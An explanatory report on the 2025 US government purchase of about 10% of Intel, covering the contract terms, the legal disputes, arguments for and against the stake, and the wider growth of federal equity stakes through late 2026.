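# The 2025 US government stake in Intel as a precedent for state ownership of AI-critical firms

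## What did the US government get from Intel, and what did it give?

On 22 August 2025 the United States government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in return for releasing $8.9 billion in subsidies it had already awarded the company. The government has taken shares in private firms before, most famously during the 2008 banking crisis, but Congress had passed a law for that purpose then and had passed none for Intel. The terms matter beyond chipmaking because the Intel contract is the closest precedent for proposals made in 2026 that the government own part of AI companies such as OpenAI.

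### Intel before the deal

Intel both designs and manufactures chips, while much of the industry splits these jobs between different companies. Foundries manufacture chips designed by others. The largest, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes processors for firms such as Nvidia that own no factories. For decades Intel used its plants only for its own designs. In 2021, according to CSIS's *Too Good to Lose*, new chief executive Pat Gelsinger announced a plan to win outside customers and spend tens of billions of dollars on new factories.

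The plan came late. Paisner (2026), in *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*, an Intel shareholder's lawsuit against the company's directors, lists the earlier missteps: Intel declined to make the iPhone's processor, turned down a chance to invest in OpenAI in 2017 and largely missed the AI boom. It lost $16.6 billion in the third quarter of 2024. Gelsinger left that December, and Lip-Bu Tan, a venture capitalist and former Intel director, took over in March 2025. By August, four other former directors wanted to separate the foundry business from the rest of the company, complaining that Intel was on its fourth chief executive in seven years with little improvement (Fortune, 2025).

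By then, the government had promised Intel a lot of money under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that funds semiconductor manufacturing in the United States. The law provided $39 billion in grants, which recipients keep as long as they meet the conditions. According to ITIF's *The Trump Administration Should Refrain From Taking Equity in Semiconductor Companies* (2025), the grants were meant to narrow the cost gap between making chips in America and making them elsewhere.

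Intel won two awards. The larger, under the Direct Funding Agreement of November 2024, offered up to $7.865 billion for plants in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon. The other came from Secure Enclave, a programme that pays Intel to make secure chips for the US military. Clifford Chance (2025), the law firm that advised the Commerce Department on both awards, put the second at up to $3 billion; the figure in the August 2025 contract is $3.175 billion.

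Commerce paid the main grant in instalments as Intel reached project milestones, and it could suspend or cancel payments if Intel failed to finish a project on time. By the end of June 2025, Intel had received $2.2 billion and had asked for another $850 million that it had earned. Its finance chief, David Zinsner, had told investors in December 2024 that the agreement was "ironclad". But in March 2025 President Trump urged Congress to get rid of the CHIPS Act, and that month, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026), his administration put the rest of Intel's money on hold to renegotiate.

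### August 2025

The deal took just over two weeks. On 5 August Republican Senator Tom Cotton wrote to Intel's chairman about Tan's investments in Chinese companies and his years running Cadence Design Systems, a chip-design software firm that had recently pleaded guilty to illegal sales to a Chinese military university. Two days later Trump posted that Tan was "highly CONFLICTED and must resign, immediately". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Urges Intel CEO to Step Down, Calling Him ‘Conflicted’* (2025) noted that Trump gave no evidence of what the conflicts were. Tan wrote to Intel's staff that he had always worked within the highest legal and ethical standards.

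On 11 August Tan met Trump in the Oval Office. Calcalist reported that the only cabinet members who joined them were Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Afterwards Trump praised Tan's "amazing story" and said that cabinet members would keep talking to him (Woodhouse, 2025, *Trump says Intel CEO has ‘amazing story,’ sets Cabinet talks*). Trump later said he had told Tan that the United States should get 10% of Intel, and that Tan had said he would consider it.

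Lutnick publicly confirmed the talks on 19 August. Bloomberg Law's *US Seeks Intel Stake Without Governance Rights, Lutnick Says* (2025) quoted him as saying, "It's not governance, we're just converting what was a grant under Biden." Intel's board discussed the matter on 14, 20 and 22 August. It approved the contract on 22 August, and Intel announced it the same day. On 25 August, Trump wrote that he had paid "ZERO" for shares worth about $11 billion.

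### The price

Intel created new shares for the government, each carrying a vote and a claim on part of the company's value. This diluted existing shareholders, leaving each with a smaller percentage of the company. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), filed with the securities regulator on 25 August, divides the new shares into two batches.

| Source of the money | Amount | Shares | Price per share |
|---|---|---|---|
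| Direct Funding Agreement, paid early | $5,695,000,000 | 274,583,000 | $20.74 |
| Secure Enclave, paid over time | $3,174,800,000 | 158,740,000 | $20.00 |
| Total | $8,869,800,000 | 433,323,000 | $20.47 |

Intel's stock closed at $24.80 on 22 August. At that price the full bundle was worth $10.7 billion, close to Trump's figure, and the government's discount was about 17%, or $1.9 billion. The well-known 9.9% figure is based on the number of shares in June, before Intel issued any to the government. If the total includes the new shares, the stake is nearer 9.0%.

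None of the $8.9 billion was new spending. According to Intel's announcement, which called the money an "investment", $5.7 billion came from grants "previously awarded, but not yet paid" and $3.2 billion from the Secure Enclave program. Including the $2.2 billion Intel had already received, the federal total was about $11 billion both before and after the deal. The deal changed the timing and conditions of the payments and what the government received in exchange.

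Whether the government paid "zero" therefore depends on what Intel would have received otherwise. If the money was certain to arrive, Intel gave away stock worth $10.7 billion in exchange for earlier payment and looser conditions. If the administration could have withheld the money for good, the deal looks more like a sale of the same stock at a discount, for $8.9 billion in cash. The truth lies somewhere between. Intel was close to certain to receive the $850 million it had earned by June, and perhaps more, because it certified when the deal closed that it had spent at least $7.865 billion on eligible costs, the full value of the main award. But this spending did not mean that Intel had reached every milestone, and Commerce had kept the right to withhold payment for unfinished projects.

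### The escrow rule

The government received the first batch of shares when the deal closed on 27 August. The second batch went into escrow, to be released as Intel receives each Secure Enclave instalment. The government gets one share for every $20 paid.

Intel may never receive all of that money. If $1 billion were still unpaid when Intel's eligibility for the programme ended, 50 million shares would remain in escrow, at $20 a share. Under the contract, the government would get 25 million of them for free, the other 25 million would be cancelled, and Intel would lose its claim to the $1 billion. The reason for the shortfall doesn't matter, whether Intel fails to meet the programme's terms or the government decides not to pay.

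At first, this gave the government an odd incentive to withhold the last $1 billion. With the stock at $24.80, paying it would have brought shares worth $1.24 billion, a gain of $240 million, while withholding it would have brought free shares worth $620 million. Paying is the better bargain only above $40 a share. TechSpot gives a closing price of $57.40 for 27 November 2026, so for now the government has a financial incentive to pay Intel. This calculation leaves out the value of the chips, which the Pentagon presumably wants more than a profit on the stock.

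### Warrants, votes and resale

The government also received warrants, which are rights to buy new shares at a fixed price. They cover 240,516,150 shares, roughly another 5% of Intel, at $20 each. The government can use them only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business falls below 51%, and they expire on 27 August 2030, five years after the deal closed.

The warrants penalize a break-up of the kind that the four former directors had proposed two weeks before the deal. If Intel sold control of its factories, the government could buy shares at $20 each, whatever the market price. This discount would cost Intel's other shareholders more as the stock rises, from about $1.15 billion at a share price of $24.80 to about $9 billion at $57.40.

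In other respects the stake is passive. The government has no board seat and no special right to information. It must vote for the board's nominees and proposals and against any that the board does not recommend, unless doing so would break the law. It may vote as it likes in three cases:

- when the vote concerns an action that would breach the share contract or the warrants;
- when the proposal would end, unwind or otherwise materially harm Intel's relationship with the US government;
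- when the proposal would materially harm Intel's ability to meet its obligations under the contract or the warrants.

The second exception is the broadest. Intel's relationship with the government includes military contracts, subsidies and export licences, and a large sale or a foreign partnership could plausibly affect any of them. Passive ownership also doesn't limit the government's other powers over Intel. In the risk warnings that accompanied the deal, Intel told investors that the government's "substantial additional powers" over the laws and regulations that affect the company, along with the stake, might deter future partners or buyers.

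The government could not sell its Intel shares during the first year. Since 27 August 2026 it has been able to sell them, but only through broadly syndicated offerings, in which a group of banks sells the shares to many investors. It therefore cannot sell a block of shares to a single buyer of its choosing. Shares still in escrow must stay there until Intel receives the matching payment.

### The conditions that went and those that stayed

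On the day of the closing, Intel and Commerce also changed the Direct Funding Agreement. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 29 August, they removed the project milestones and most other conditions on payment. They also removed the workforce rules, except where other law requires them, and a clause that entitled Commerce to a percentage of each project's cumulative free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) above a set threshold.

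That last clause complicates the administration's argument for the deal. Lutnick had attacked the CHIPS Act for handing out subsidies with no return to taxpayers, yet the Biden-era contract gave taxpayers a share in any project that did unusually well. The 2025 deal replaced that right with stock, a broader claim whose value rises and falls with the whole company. The government can sell the stock, but owning it does not oblige Intel to finish a factory in Ohio.

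The remaining conditions mostly concern China and how Intel spends the money. Intel may not spend CHIPS Act money on dividends, share buybacks or plants outside the United States. It still faces limits on expanding chipmaking in certain foreign countries, on joint research and licensing with certain foreign entities, and on any change of control involving a "foreign entity of concern", the law's term for organisations with ties to rival governments. If Intel breaks these rules, Commerce may be able to demand some or all of the money back.

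Intel described the result as "permanency of capital". Besides the shares, it gave up a benefit of grants, which would have lowered its future operating costs. Intel warned that money received in exchange for stock would not. It also warned that other governments that support its factories might ask for shares too, and that US government ownership could bring new restrictions abroad, where Intel made 76% of its sales in 2024.

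### Did the CHIPS Act allow it?

Lutnick's department has interpreted its discretion over grants as allowing it to ask for shares. In *Intel and the New State Capitalism*, Tierney (2025), a law professor at Chicago-Kent, calls that a leap from a power to spend to a power to invest. He argues that the CHIPS Act authorised only grants, and cites Congress's failure to adopt an amendment from Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren that would have required equity stakes. The amendment's failure offers limited support for his argument, because Congress could decline to require equity stakes without banning them.

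The Justice Department, which is defending Commerce in court, argues that the CHIPS Act expressly allows the arrangement, TechSpot reports. The closest wording seems to be in *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, which lets the Secretary of Commerce enter into contracts, grants "and other transactions" on "such terms as the Secretary considers appropriate". Other departments have relied on similarly broad language. Financier Worldwide's *The legal playbook behind America's new industrial equity deals* describes a planned $1 billion Pentagon investment in a missile business through a fund with a similar clause. But the CHIPS clause does not mention shares, and neither does a neighbouring clause that lets the Secretary require payments from applicants as a condition of support, so "expressly" is too strong.

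Peter Harrell, a former economic official in the Biden White House, told PBS that the Act clearly authorised grants, and that doubt about the legality of ownership was one reason the government had not asked for it earlier. But Tierney also quotes Harrell's view that the government has "colorable legal authority" to take stakes in companies much more often than it has done. Lawyers call an argument colorable if it is good enough to make in court, even though it might not win.

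Dorf on Law's *Are Government Stakes in Private Enterprises the New Tariffs?* (2025) objects more bluntly that Congress never cancelled the CHIPS Act money, and that money belongs to the recipient once the government grants it. This is persuasive for the $2.2 billion Intel had already received, but less so for money it could collect only by meeting further conditions.

Intel told investors that courts, Congress or the executive branch could find all or part of the deal "unauthorized, void or voidable", and that Commerce was the only part of the government that had promised not to challenge it. Commerce can also amend the terms on its own to comply with future federal law.

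### Did Intel agree freely?

The shareholder behind the lawsuit, Richard Paisner, sued on 5 March 2026 in Delaware, where Intel is incorporated. His suit is mainly derivative, meaning a shareholder brings a claim on the company's behalf because its directors will not. Paisner makes two main claims. The first is that no law lets Commerce acquire stock in a listed company this way, which would make the contract void. The second is that the directors breached their duties when they "caved to the government's extortion" and gave away stock for money that Intel had already earned or was entitled to.

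Paisner says the directors had no legal opinion that the deal was lawful. Their law firm, Skadden, had promised $100 million of free legal work in an agreement with the administration five months earlier. Paisner also objects to the voting rule, which he says gave the directors control of almost a tenth of the votes when they could have issued non-voting stock. This objection somewhat weakens the extortion claim, because it describes a term the directors got for themselves.

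Court records that became public in November 2026 give the best view so far of the pressure on Intel. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) summarises *WIRED* magazine's reporting on them. According to Intel's notes of a call, David Shapiro, a lawyer at the Commerce Department, told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" and said the president expected to announce the deal that Friday. According to a summary for the directors, Shapiro accepted that they could refuse, but warned that "rejection will have consequences" that he could not predict. He suggested they weigh the value of having the administration on Intel's side, including with customers. According to the board's minutes, the economic terms "were not, in their current form, attractive to the company", but the board approved the deal two days later.

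Intel's lawyers argue in their motion to dismiss the case that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. The minutes are compatible with that, since a board that meant to ask for changes might say "in their current form". Immediate release was also worth a good deal to a company whose payments had been on hold since March. But Trump asked for 10% of Intel on 11 August, and on 22 August Intel agreed to give up 9.9% for money it was already due to receive if it met its milestones. The directors may well have bargained over the details and still had little choice about the stake.

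Commerce moved the case to federal court on 10 April 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026) reported. Taylor-Kale, who ran industrial policy at the Pentagon until 2025, welcomed the suit in *Trump administration’s dealing in companies is on shaky ground* (2026) as a check that Congress seemed unable to provide. Paisner wants the court to cancel the government's shares and warrants, return the escrowed stock to Intel and award damages, but he does not propose that Intel give back the $5.695 billion. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

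## Why might a government need to own part of a chipmaker?

Days after the Intel deal was announced, Ben Thompson defended it in *U.S. Intel*, an article in his technology newsletter Stratechery, and said he was in a "rather lonely position". He accepted everything the critics said about the harms of government ownership but still called the purchase the "least bad option". His argument covers where the best chips come from and what it would take to persuade other companies to use Intel's factories.

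### Dependence on Taiwan

Nearly every piece of modern equipment contains a processor, including weapons. Older factories around the world can make the simpler ones, but leading-edge chips, which require the most advanced manufacturing processes in production, are made mostly in Taiwan, where TSMC has its main plants. Samsung makes advanced chips in South Korea, though largely for its own products. Both countries are within easy reach of Chinese missiles. Military planners have to prepare for a war over Taiwan that may never come, and the growth of AI makes the possible loss of leading-edge chip supplies more serious, because AI depends on them.

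Thompson also thinks that American limits on chip sales to China could hasten a war. In his view, China has held off partly because its relative position improves every year. If the United States were about to gain a military lead from AI that ran on Taiwanese chips, and China could not buy the same chips, waiting would look worse.

TSMC also has plants in Arizona, where a fifth phase of expansion is on the way, according to EconoTimes' *Intel CFO Says Foundry Clients Are Considering Equity Investments* (2026). Thompson answers that these plants rely on a headquarters and engineers in Taiwan and might not keep running without them. That is a good reason to worry about a war in the next few years, but the argument weakens as TSMC's American operation grows. He also concedes that a successful Intel would not end the dependence on Taiwan, which covers ordinary chips as well as advanced ones,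 though he considers Intel's success a prerequisite for ending it.

### Why a chip factory needs so many customers

The cost of a leading-edge factory has risen from hundreds of millions of dollars to tens of billions, and the owner pays most of that whether the factory is full or half empty. Suppose a factory costs $20 billion and its equipment lasts five years. If it processes 500,000 wafers a year (the silicon discs on which chips are made), the factory costs $8,000 per wafer. At 250,000 wafers a year it costs $16,000 per wafer, before wages and materials, and a rival with full factories can charge much less. Making more chips also gives engineers more practice at finding and fixing defects.

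Smartphones provided that volume, but Intel missed the market for them. Apple's orders in particular helped pay for TSMC's progress. Intel's mistake took a long time to show because the growth of cloud computing kept up demand for its server chips. In 2013, Thompson urged the company to start making other firms' chips, but its stock rose for the next eight years.

He concludes from this history that a country that abandons leading-edge chipmaking will not get it back, and that no startup could take Intel's place. The second point matters because a common objection to propping up an old company is that it crowds out new ones. A newcomer would need hundreds of billions of dollars and decades of learning, and would then have to win customers from TSMC. Those customers would have little reason to move, because the chip is a small part of the cost of most systems and a bad one can ruin a product.

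Thompson's claim that there is no way back is a forecast, and he offers no example of a country that tried and failed. TSMC is a partial counterexample, since it started in 1987 well behind Intel, with Taiwan's government as its largest shareholder, and eventually overtook Intel. But that took about three decades, which is roughly his point.

### The promise to stay

In July 2025 Tan told investors that Intel's own products had been enough to justify its manufacturing processes through 18A, its newest. The next one, 14A, would cost so much that Intel also needed "a meaningful external customer", he said, and he would invest only when confident of the returns.

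This left Intel and its potential customers each waiting for the other to commit. A customer has to design its chip around a particular manufacturing process, which is slow and expensive, and it won't do that for a factory that might close. Intel would not build the factory without the customer. Intel could also give up manufacturing altogether, since TSMC already made some of its chips. Thompson argues that this would make Intel a much more profitable business after some painful write-offs. Customers knew Intel had this incentive to leave, so they had little reason to trust a promise to stay.

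According to Thompson, the government's stake solves this by adding an "implicit promise" that the foundry will survive. He sees no credible way for the government to make that promise without "skin in the game".

He says of the plan that there is "a very good chance this won't work", calls Intel a mess that is hostile to customers, and agrees that government involvement in private business almost always ends badly. But he faults Scott Lincicome, a vice president at the libertarian Cato Institute whom he answers at length, for listing the harms without dealing with the danger to Taiwan.

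### What the contract commits Intel to

The contract commits Intel to much less than Thompson's argument requires. It does not oblige Intel to develop 14A or any later process. The warrants penalise Intel only if it gives up majority ownership of the foundry. Intel could therefore make the exit Thompson fears by cancelling 14A, running down its newest plants and buying from TSMC, and the government could not use its warrants as long as Intel still owned its factories. The warrants also expire in 2030, and Thompson expects the real problems in the 2030s and beyond.

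The government's votes add little influence. Managers and directors normally decide which manufacturing process a company develops, without a shareholder vote. If a plan to leave manufacturing came to a vote, the government could probably oppose it under an exception to its duty to vote with the board, but it would have only about a tenth of the votes.

Owning shares may even give the government a financial reason to welcome the closure of Intel's factories, if the company would be more profitable without them. The government would still object on national security grounds, but it had those grounds before it owned any shares.

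The stake's contribution is political. A president who has boasted about the investment would not want Intel to close its best factories, and a customer might reasonably expect Washington to rescue the foundry if it ran short of money. The administration could also press a wavering board through tariffs, export licences and military contracts. This makes an exit less likely, but the effect depends on who is in office. Intel plans to make 14A chips in large numbers from 2028, and the current presidential term ends in January 2029.

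### Guarantees, grants and tariffs

Thompson had earlier preferred other remedies. In 2024 he argued that the government should support demand for Intel's manufacturing, and that December he proposed splitting the company. Broadcom, Qualcomm or a private equity firm would take the design business, while the government would fund an independent foundry and subsidise AI companies that had their chips made there. He called saving Intel the "true Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. He meant that it would be very expensive and might make no commercial sense, but was still worth doing. By August 2025 he thought supporting demand was no longer enough, because Tan had said publicly that Intel might stop developing leading-edge manufacturing processes.

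Yet a purchase guarantee seems the most direct answer to the problem Tan described. The government could promise to buy a certain number of 14A wafers, or to pay part of the bill for companies that ordered them. The contract could name the process and the dates, and Intel would lose the money if it quit. Lincicome (2026), in *The Government’s Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected*, describes a similar arrangement with MP Materials, a critical minerals company. The government took a stake and also guaranteed purchases at a price well above the market rate, which Lincicome counts as favouritism.

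Chips would be harder to support this way than minerals. A phone maker has to trust that Intel's process will work and be ready on time, and a subsidy would not make up for a failed product. A guarantee on this scale would probably also need new money from Congress. The Intel stake needed none, which may explain part of its appeal.

The government already had conditional grants, whose milestones gave it more specific control over what Intel built than a tenth of the shares does. The August 2025 deal removed those milestones. But grants help build a factory and don't bring in customers, so Intel could have met every milestone and still had no outside customer for its 14A manufacturing process.

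A tariff on imported chips would raise the cost of using TSMC's plants in Taiwan and push customers towards factories in the United States. TSMC's plants in Arizona would benefit as well as Intel's, so a tariff could reduce the danger from a war over Taiwan without keeping an American company at the leading edge. Buyers would pay more in the meantime. Tariffs also let an administration bargain with companies by offering exemptions, such as the one Apple wanted.

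### The pressure on Apple

Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, visited the White House in August 2025 to ask for a tariff exemption. Trump and Lutnick reportedly pressed him to have Apple's chips made in Intel's factories. Apple got the exemption. Ten months later Trump announced a deal between Apple and Intel, which reportedly surprised Intel's own executives. Lincicome, who compiled these press reports, adds that Nvidia and SpaceX reportedly faced similar pressure before announcing their own arrangements with Intel.

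Thompson had already counted such pressure as a benefit, writing that it was "exactly what Intel needs" because orders would bring in money and the practice Intel needs to improve. Lincicome sees it as corrupting and had warned that it would weaken the companies that gave in. They could both be right about the effects, since Intel would benefit and Apple would be harmed. They disagree over whether keeping Intel in manufacturing justifies that harm.

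However, the reports fit poorly with the argument about credible promises, because a company that orders from Intel to please the White House does not need much faith in Intel's future. The administration's leverage over Apple also came from the tariff, which it would have had without owning any of Intel. The shares give the administration an extra motive to press companies to order from Intel, because large orders raise the value of the government's stake.

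### Orders and announcements

On 18 November 2026 Tan said that Intel had "just signed the first customer" for 18A. He did not name the company, and the size of the order is not public. *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* (Stan, 2026) reports that the customer will use 18A-P, an improved version of 18A. In June, 18A-P entered risk production, the stage at which a chipmaker proves a process in small batches. Socionext, a Japanese chip designer, had already said in August that it would develop chips on 18A-P, and Intel did not explain how the new deal differed.

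Microsoft has expanded a deal to use Intel's packaging technology, which joins several chips into one unit, according to *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026). Intel expects packaging to become a large business, but the chips can come from another company's factory, so the deal is weak evidence about whether Microsoft trusts Intel to make them.

The Apple deal is much less certain. Reports have linked Apple to 18A-P for future Mac processors, but as of 19 November neither company had confirmed an agreement. SpaceX's announced tie-up is not the same as an order for chips. Hart (2026), in *Intel's $2.1B Foundry Loss Fuels Open AI Chip Play*, says Tesla has signed up for 14A. This would be important if true, but the same article lists Microsoft as a signed 18A customer, two days before Tan announced the first one.

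SoftBank and Nvidia have bought about $7 billion of Intel stock between them, including $2 billion by SoftBank. In its October results, Intel (2025) presented these investments and the government's money as strengthening its finances, not as orders for the foundry.

Some foundry customers may now do something similar. On 1 December 2026 Zinsner, the finance chief, said that several were considering equity investments, but he didn't name them. Shilov (2026), in *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity investments, CFO reveals*, reports that customers are also considering prepayments to secure factory space, and that Intel says it doesn't need to raise money. A prepayment would be the better sign for the foundry, because the customer would be paying for chips. A company can own Intel stock without needing its factories, as SoftBank does.

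### 14A and the foundry's losses

Intel has now made the commitment that Thompson wanted. In April 2026, several customers were evaluating its upcoming processes, according to Intel's *1Q2026 Earnings Call* (2026). In June, *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) still described 14A as depending on two deadlines that year. In July, Tan announced that Intel had decided to "fully commit" to making 14A chips in high volume in 2028, after a trial stage for its own products in late 2027.

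It is hard to credit the government's stake with this. In Intel's *Comments from CEO Lip-Bu Tan and CFO Dave Zinsner* (2026), Tan attributes the decision to progress with outside customers and higher demand for Intel's own products, and neither executive mentions the stake. Intel's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the same quarter still lists its efforts to win 14A commitments from "potential significant external customers" as a risk. In October Intel released a nearly finished version of the 14A design kit, which outside engineers use to plan their chips. But Blackwood (2026), in *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results*, notes that the results published that month named no new high-volume customer for the process.

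Demand for Intel's own products therefore probably explains much of the decision. AI data centres need ordinary server processors as well as specialised AI chips, and Intel's data-centre revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 78% higher than a year before. If Intel can now fill most of a 14A factory itself, the AI boom has done much of the job Thompson assigned to the government. The stake may still have helped, since the $5.7 billion arrived when Intel was short of money, and government backing may have reassured the investors who bought $23 billion of new Intel shares in 2026.

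Intel's net losses are a poor measure of how its foundry is doing. The company reported a net loss of $14.8 billion for the first half of 2026, but that included a $13.6 billion charge on the shares it holds in escrow for the government. As the stock price rises, handing over those shares at $20 each becomes more expensive for Intel, and it has to record the difference as a loss.

The foundry had an operating loss of $2.1 billion in the second quarter and $1.9 billion in the third, according to *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026). The lower manufacturing costs are a real improvement, but outside demand has barely begun to show in the accounts, because most of the foundry's revenue comes from other parts of Intel. Only $293 million of its $5.8 billion in second-quarter revenue came from outside customers. For the third quarter, subtracting the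 company's $6.3 billion of internal sales from the foundry's $6.7 billion of revenue gives an estimate of about $400 million. The same calculation is roughly accurate for the second quarter, when Intel (2026) reported internal sales of $5.5 billion. By this estimate, the foundry's third-quarter loss was nearly five times its revenue from outside customers.

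## What do the critics object to, and what has happened since?

The administration calls the deal a success despite the foundry's losses, because the government's shares are now worth about three times what they cost. Scott Lincicome, the Cato Institute critic whom Thompson answered, argued days after the announcement that the stake would do damage whether or not it made money. By October 2026, he had written in *Will Anyone Stop America's Creeping Socialism?* (Lincicome, 2026) that the problems had "already begun to materialize". The evidence is much better for some of his claims than for others.

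### Political pressure on management

In an August 2025 column for the Cato Institute, Lincicome predicted that Intel would face constant pressure to fit its decisions to the goals of whichever party held power. He asked whether Intel would build its long-delayed Ohio factory because the plant made economic sense or because Washington wanted it, and whether dividends and share buybacks would become taboo. He thought it silly to reply that the stake was passive, since Trump had got what he wanted from Intel before the government owned any of it, and his reputation as a dealmaker now depended on the share price.

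The critics have little evidence from Intel itself. Lincicome's long articles of February and August 2026 give no example of the government overruling Intel's managers since the deal. His examples come from other companies, such as Apple, which the White House reportedly pressed to use Intel's factories, and US Steel.

The government holds a golden share in US Steel, which gives it a veto over named company decisions regardless of the share's size. Trump demanded it in 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. According to *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump's State Corporatism* (Lincicome, 2026), the veto covers moving the headquarters, closing or idling plants, and pricing. In September 2025, US Steel announced that it would halt operations at its ageing plant in Granite City, Illinois. Lutnick called the chief executive to say that the president would not allow it.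 The plant stayed open, and blast furnaces that had been due for demolition are running again.

Granite City is the clearest case of the government using a stake to overrule management, but that stake was a golden share with a veto, which the government's passive shares in Intel lack. If Intel decided to close a factory, Lutnick could call Tan too, but he would have to rely on tariffs, subsidies or public embarrassment, which he could also use against a company in which the government owned no shares. Granite City is therefore good evidence against golden shares, but it only weakly supports the case against passive ones.

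### Rivals and investors

Lincicome also expects harm to companies in which the government has no stake. In his view, a federal investment in one firm makes its unbacked rivals look riskier to investors. Those rivals then have to offer a higher return to raise money, and some newcomers never get started.

Lincicome offers no measurement of this, and some evidence suggests otherwise. AMD competes with Intel in server processors and has no government stake. *Intel Is Down 58% From Its 52-Week High* (Moadel, 2026) reports that AMD's shares had risen 115% in 2026, compared with 62% for Intel's. Lincicome also reports that venture capitalists put a record $600 million into American critical-mineral startups in 2025, while the government was buying stakes in mining companies. He cites the figure to show that the stakes were unnecessary, but it also suggests that they had not deterred investment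 in companies without them. Small miners competing with state-backed ones would be a fairer test than AMD, which is large and owns no factories.

There is better evidence that investors follow the government. An executive at the investment bank Jefferies told Bloomberg that analysts now have to consider a company's relationship with the state. One investment group has applied to launch a fund that would copy the government's holdings. By August 2026, Lincicome had added that hedge funds were reportedly betting against MP Materials and other mineral companies because they thought political talk had inflated the share prices. This supports his claim that politics moves these stocks, but it also means that other investors are pushing prices back down, which should limit the waste of capital he fears.

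Customers may also deal with Intel to win the government's favour. In August 2025 Samsung was reportedly exploring a partnership with Intel to please the administration and avoid tariffs. The Cato Institute column quotes Tahra Hoops, of the technology group Chamber of Progress, who calls the effect "a shadow tax on non-Intel choices" because a company that buys chips elsewhere has to allow for the risk of retaliation.

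Lincicome also sees a risk that other governments will treat Intel, or American products that contain its chips, as distorting trade. The United States has long viewed companies with state investors this way, and it wrote that view into its trade agreement with Mexico and Canada.

### Conflicts of interest

Government investment in companies has created opportunities for cronyism. A former executive of the private equity firm Cerberus runs the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital, which can lend up to $200 billion, and Cerberus invests in the same industries. Donald Trump Jr.'s venture capital firm backs Vulcan Elements, a magnet maker in which the government has taken a stake. Lutnick's former firm has ties to USA Rare Earth, which the government also partly owns. Pat Gelsinger, who lobbied for the CHIPS Act as Intel's chief executive, now chairs xLight, a startup that received a $150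 million investment under the same law.

Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* that the president's accounts began buying Intel stock in March 2026. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says his children manage the trust that holds his assets, but he can move the stock's price with an announcement.

These are conflicts of interest, but none of them proves that an official did a favour. Lincicome gives the example of L3Harris, which won its two largest missile-propulsion agreements three months after the Pentagon invested $1 billion in its rocket-motor business. The Pentagon presumably invested because it wanted more rocket motors, so it might have placed the same orders anyway. Outsiders cannot tell whether the investment influenced the orders, and critics can fairly object to that alone.

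### From one company to thirty

Lincicome's prediction that one deal would lead to many has held up best. In February 2026 he counted direct stakes in 12 private firms, excluding US Steel. By August Cato had counted 31 deals, in industries from steel and nuclear power to quantum computing. The Commerce Department based more than a dozen of them on the CHIPS Act. According to a Daily Herald column, the department signed letters of intent with seven more companies at once that summer, all on condition that the government receive a stake.

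In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' tracker, *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, listed 30 deals worth $26.7 billion, a third of it in Intel. The totals are similar, but the counting methods differ. The Council starts its count in January 2025 and includes "quasi-equity", a loose category for arrangements that resemble ownership. Its article *How Outdated Budget Rules Are Holding Back American Industrial Policy* says that many recent stakes are really warrants attached to ordinary government loans. Some of the deals, including nine in quantum computing that the Commerce Department announced in one week, were closer to outline terms than signed contracts.

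The US Steel golden share and the Pentagon's stake in MP Materials both came before the Intel deal, earlier in the summer of 2025. But Intel was by far the largest deal, and it showed that the government could ask for shares in return for a subsidy it had already awarded. TSMC's executives reportedly considered handing back the company's CHIPS Act money to avoid a similar demand.

### The taxpayer's return

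The administration answers critics that the money was already promised, so taxpayers should get something for it. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the Intel stake was "like a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund", a state-owned fund that invests for the public. According to CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, the wider portfolio of federal stakes is also meant to reduce dependence on China and bring manufacturing back to the United States.

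Reason's *Trump Keeps Taking Equity Shares of Private Companies* (2026) replies that this assumes the government should be funding private companies at all. This objection applies more to the CHIPS Act than to the shares. Once Congress decides to fund a company, getting stock in return looks better than getting nothing. Reason also warns that a stake ties taxpayers to the company's fortunes and may lead to further investment if the company struggles. Thompson sees the same expectation of rescue as the deal's main benefit. Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at Cato, objects to officials "treating government programs as if they're running a mutual fund".

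The return on the government's stake has so far been large and very unstable. The June and November prices below come from Phillips (2026), *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, and the latest price comes from International Business Times (2026), *Intel Stock Falls More Than 5% as Chip Sell-Off Erases Thursday Gains*.

| Date | Price per share | Value of 433.3 million shares |
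|---|---|---|
| August 2025, contract price | $20.47 | $8.9 billion |
| 22 June 2026, record close | $140.94 | $61.1 billion |
| 6 November 2026 | $56.28 | $24.4 billion |
| 3 December 2026 | $63.06 | $27.3 billion |

A report that OpenAI's revenue had stalled set off a fall in chip stocks, and by midday on 4 December Intel's share price had slipped to $59.70, which valued the whole stake at $25.9 billion. All these values include the shares still in escrow. On 2 July Trump told CNBC, "I think we made 60 or $70 billion in eight months." The paper gain at the record close was about $52 billion.

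A gain of this size does not show that the policy worked, because the stock can rise for other reasons. The government bought the stake to keep advanced chipmaking in American hands, so the policy should be judged by whether Intel's foundry wins customers and keeps up with TSMC. Intel's custom chip business has grown from $200 million a year to more than $5 billion since Tan arrived, according to Moadel, and its data-centre sales have risen sharply. Nvidia paid $23.28 a share for $5 billion of Intel stock in a deal that closed in December 2025, and by early November that stock was worth $12 billion. Shares in the chip companies Arm and Marvell also hit records in June and then lost more than half their value, so Intel's rise and fall owe a lot to changing hopes for AI.

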